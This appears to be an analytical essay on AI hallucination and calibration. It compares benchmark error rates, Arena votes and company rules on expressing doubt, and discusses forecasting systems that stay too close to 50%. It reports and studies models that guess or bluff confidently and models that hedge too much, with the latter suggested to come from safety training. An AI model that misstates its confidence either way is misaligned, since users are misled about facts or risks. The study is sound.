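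Different tests can give very different hallucination rates for the same model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first published a rate of 4.2% and then changed it to 2% (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis put it at 51%. The 2% and 51% figures could both be right if OpenAI was counting errors among all answers to more ordinary questions.

The differences between companies show that developers don't have to build models that guess half the time. A developer can also lower its rate quickly. On the older version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

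The model that guesses least is not necessarily the best one to use. In the table, the scores with one point off are Artificial Analysis's own, and the others are what the scores would be under the stricter penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. The counts of wrong answers, and of right answers for Opus 5.5, are approximate because they are calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | Right, out of 100 | Wrong | Score with 1 point off per mistake | 3 points off | 9 points off |
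|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best published score, although these figures imply that it gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. It still scores best because it knows more, so there are fewer such questions. If each wrong answer loses three points, which suits a user who wants an answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, Fable and the two Gemini models score about the same. If each wrong answer loses nine points, Argon is clearly ahead.

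Developers may also let models guess because declining to answer would deprive users of too many good answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models can estimate their average error rate much better than they can tell which particular answers are wrong. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. Out of 100 questions, the user would get about 37 right answers and two wrong ones, instead of 75 and 25. Many users would reasonably prefer to get all 100 answers, at least if they could check them, so a high guessing rate doesn't show that users like bluffing.

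### What users vote for

The best public data on users' preferences come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had more than nine million votes on text answers. Its top two models were Gemini 4 Carbon (rated 1,527) and Gemini 4 Argon (1,520), the two models with very low guessing rates. Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth (1,507).

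Ratings of this kind translate into votes. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the expected share of votes it wins against the other, leaving ties aside, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Carbon leads Opus 5.5 by 20 points, so it should beat it about 53% of the time. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings, gives margins of error of 10 points for Carbon and 6 for Opus 5.5, so the true lead could be larger or close to zero.

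OpenAI's models do much worse with voters than on tests. In early November, GPT-6 Astra was third on Artificial Analysis's general index but 36th on Arena (Souissi, 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). Opus 5.5 had the same guessing rate as GPT-6 Astra but came near the top of Arena, so something other than voters' dislike of guessing must explain most of the gap between the two.

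At most, the rankings show that a model can decline to guess and still be popular. The models differ in many other ways, so the rankings don't show that declining made the Gemini models popular. Most everyday requests don't require a model to recall an obscure fact, so few voters will have seen a model decline. Those who did usually had to vote without knowing which answer was right.

Arena could test this more directly by looking at votes on factual questions where one model gave a wrong answer and the other said it didn't know. If voters usually chose the wrong answer, that would be good evidence of demand for bluffing. Arena could also show some of these voters the correct answer and ask them to vote again, to see whether they still preferred the bluff. Even then, voters have nothing at stake, and people may choose more carefully when paying for an assistant or using one at work.

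### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that tell their models to be open about doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks the outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

When a model should hedge depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, not just on their ranking. Suppose a plain right answer scores 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.5, silence 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −2. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, hedging scores 0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than silence when *p* is above 50%. A plain answer scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than hedging when *p* is above 75%. If a plain wrong answer loses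 5 points instead of 2, the model should give a plain answer only when *p* is above 90%. Under the Model Spec, models should accordingly take particular care when a mistake could do serious harm.

Under the 2025 Model Spec, models should also express doubt in ordinary conversational language and avoid percentages unless the user requests them or they clearly suit the context. This makes conversation more natural, but it steers models away from "a 57% chance" and towards "I'm not sure", even though only the second reduces trust in human advisers. If OpenAI worries that hedging will put users off, models might lose less trust by expressing doubt in numbers.

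Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It says Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should admit when it doesn't know something. It also warns against vague, overcautious answers and needless caveats.

Both companies' models still guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer in Artificial Analysis's test. This may be a smaller breach of the companies' rules than it seems, because the test has no separate category for hedged mistakes. A model that writes "Probably 1912, but please check" may get the same mark as one that just writes "1912", though the Model Spec treats the first as the better answer. Testers would have to record how sure each wrong answer sounded to find out how well the companies follow their own rules.

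### Assistants as forecasters

Language models have often made the opposite mistake when asked how likely something is to happen. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forecasting system built from language models that searched the news and combined several forecasts. Its average Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowds on forecasting websites (lower is better). The system was fairly well calibrated overall, but it rarely gave very low probabilities, so it did worse than the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. The researchers suggest that safety training had made the underlying model hedge.

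Alur and colleagues had to correct the same tendency in a much stronger system from 2025, which they report matched superforecasters on a standard test (*AIA Forecaster*). They found that language models tend to keep their forecasts too close to 50%, so they moved the forecasts towards 0 or 1.

Developers can make such a correction by raising the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 2, a forecast of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes about 6% (1 to 16), a forecast of 80% becomes about 94%, and 50% stays the same. This is an improvement only if events given a 20% chance happen about 6% of the time, so the developers need a record of past forecasts to choose the power. The correction also can't help a model that gives likely and unlikely events the same probability.

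Underconfidence can be expensive even when it hardly affects a forecaster's score. Suppose an accident that would cost £10 million has a 3% chance of happening, and an assistant puts the chance at 12%. The error adds only 0.09², or about 0.008, to the assistant's expected Brier score. But it raises the apparent expected loss from £300,000 to £1.2 million, so a company might spend £500,000 to prevent the accident when it should have spent less than £300,000.

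Training an assistant to hedge more in every answer would therefore be a poor way to fix overconfidence. It might stop the assistant from making up someone's birthday, but it could also make users even more likely to mistake a 3% risk for a 12% one.
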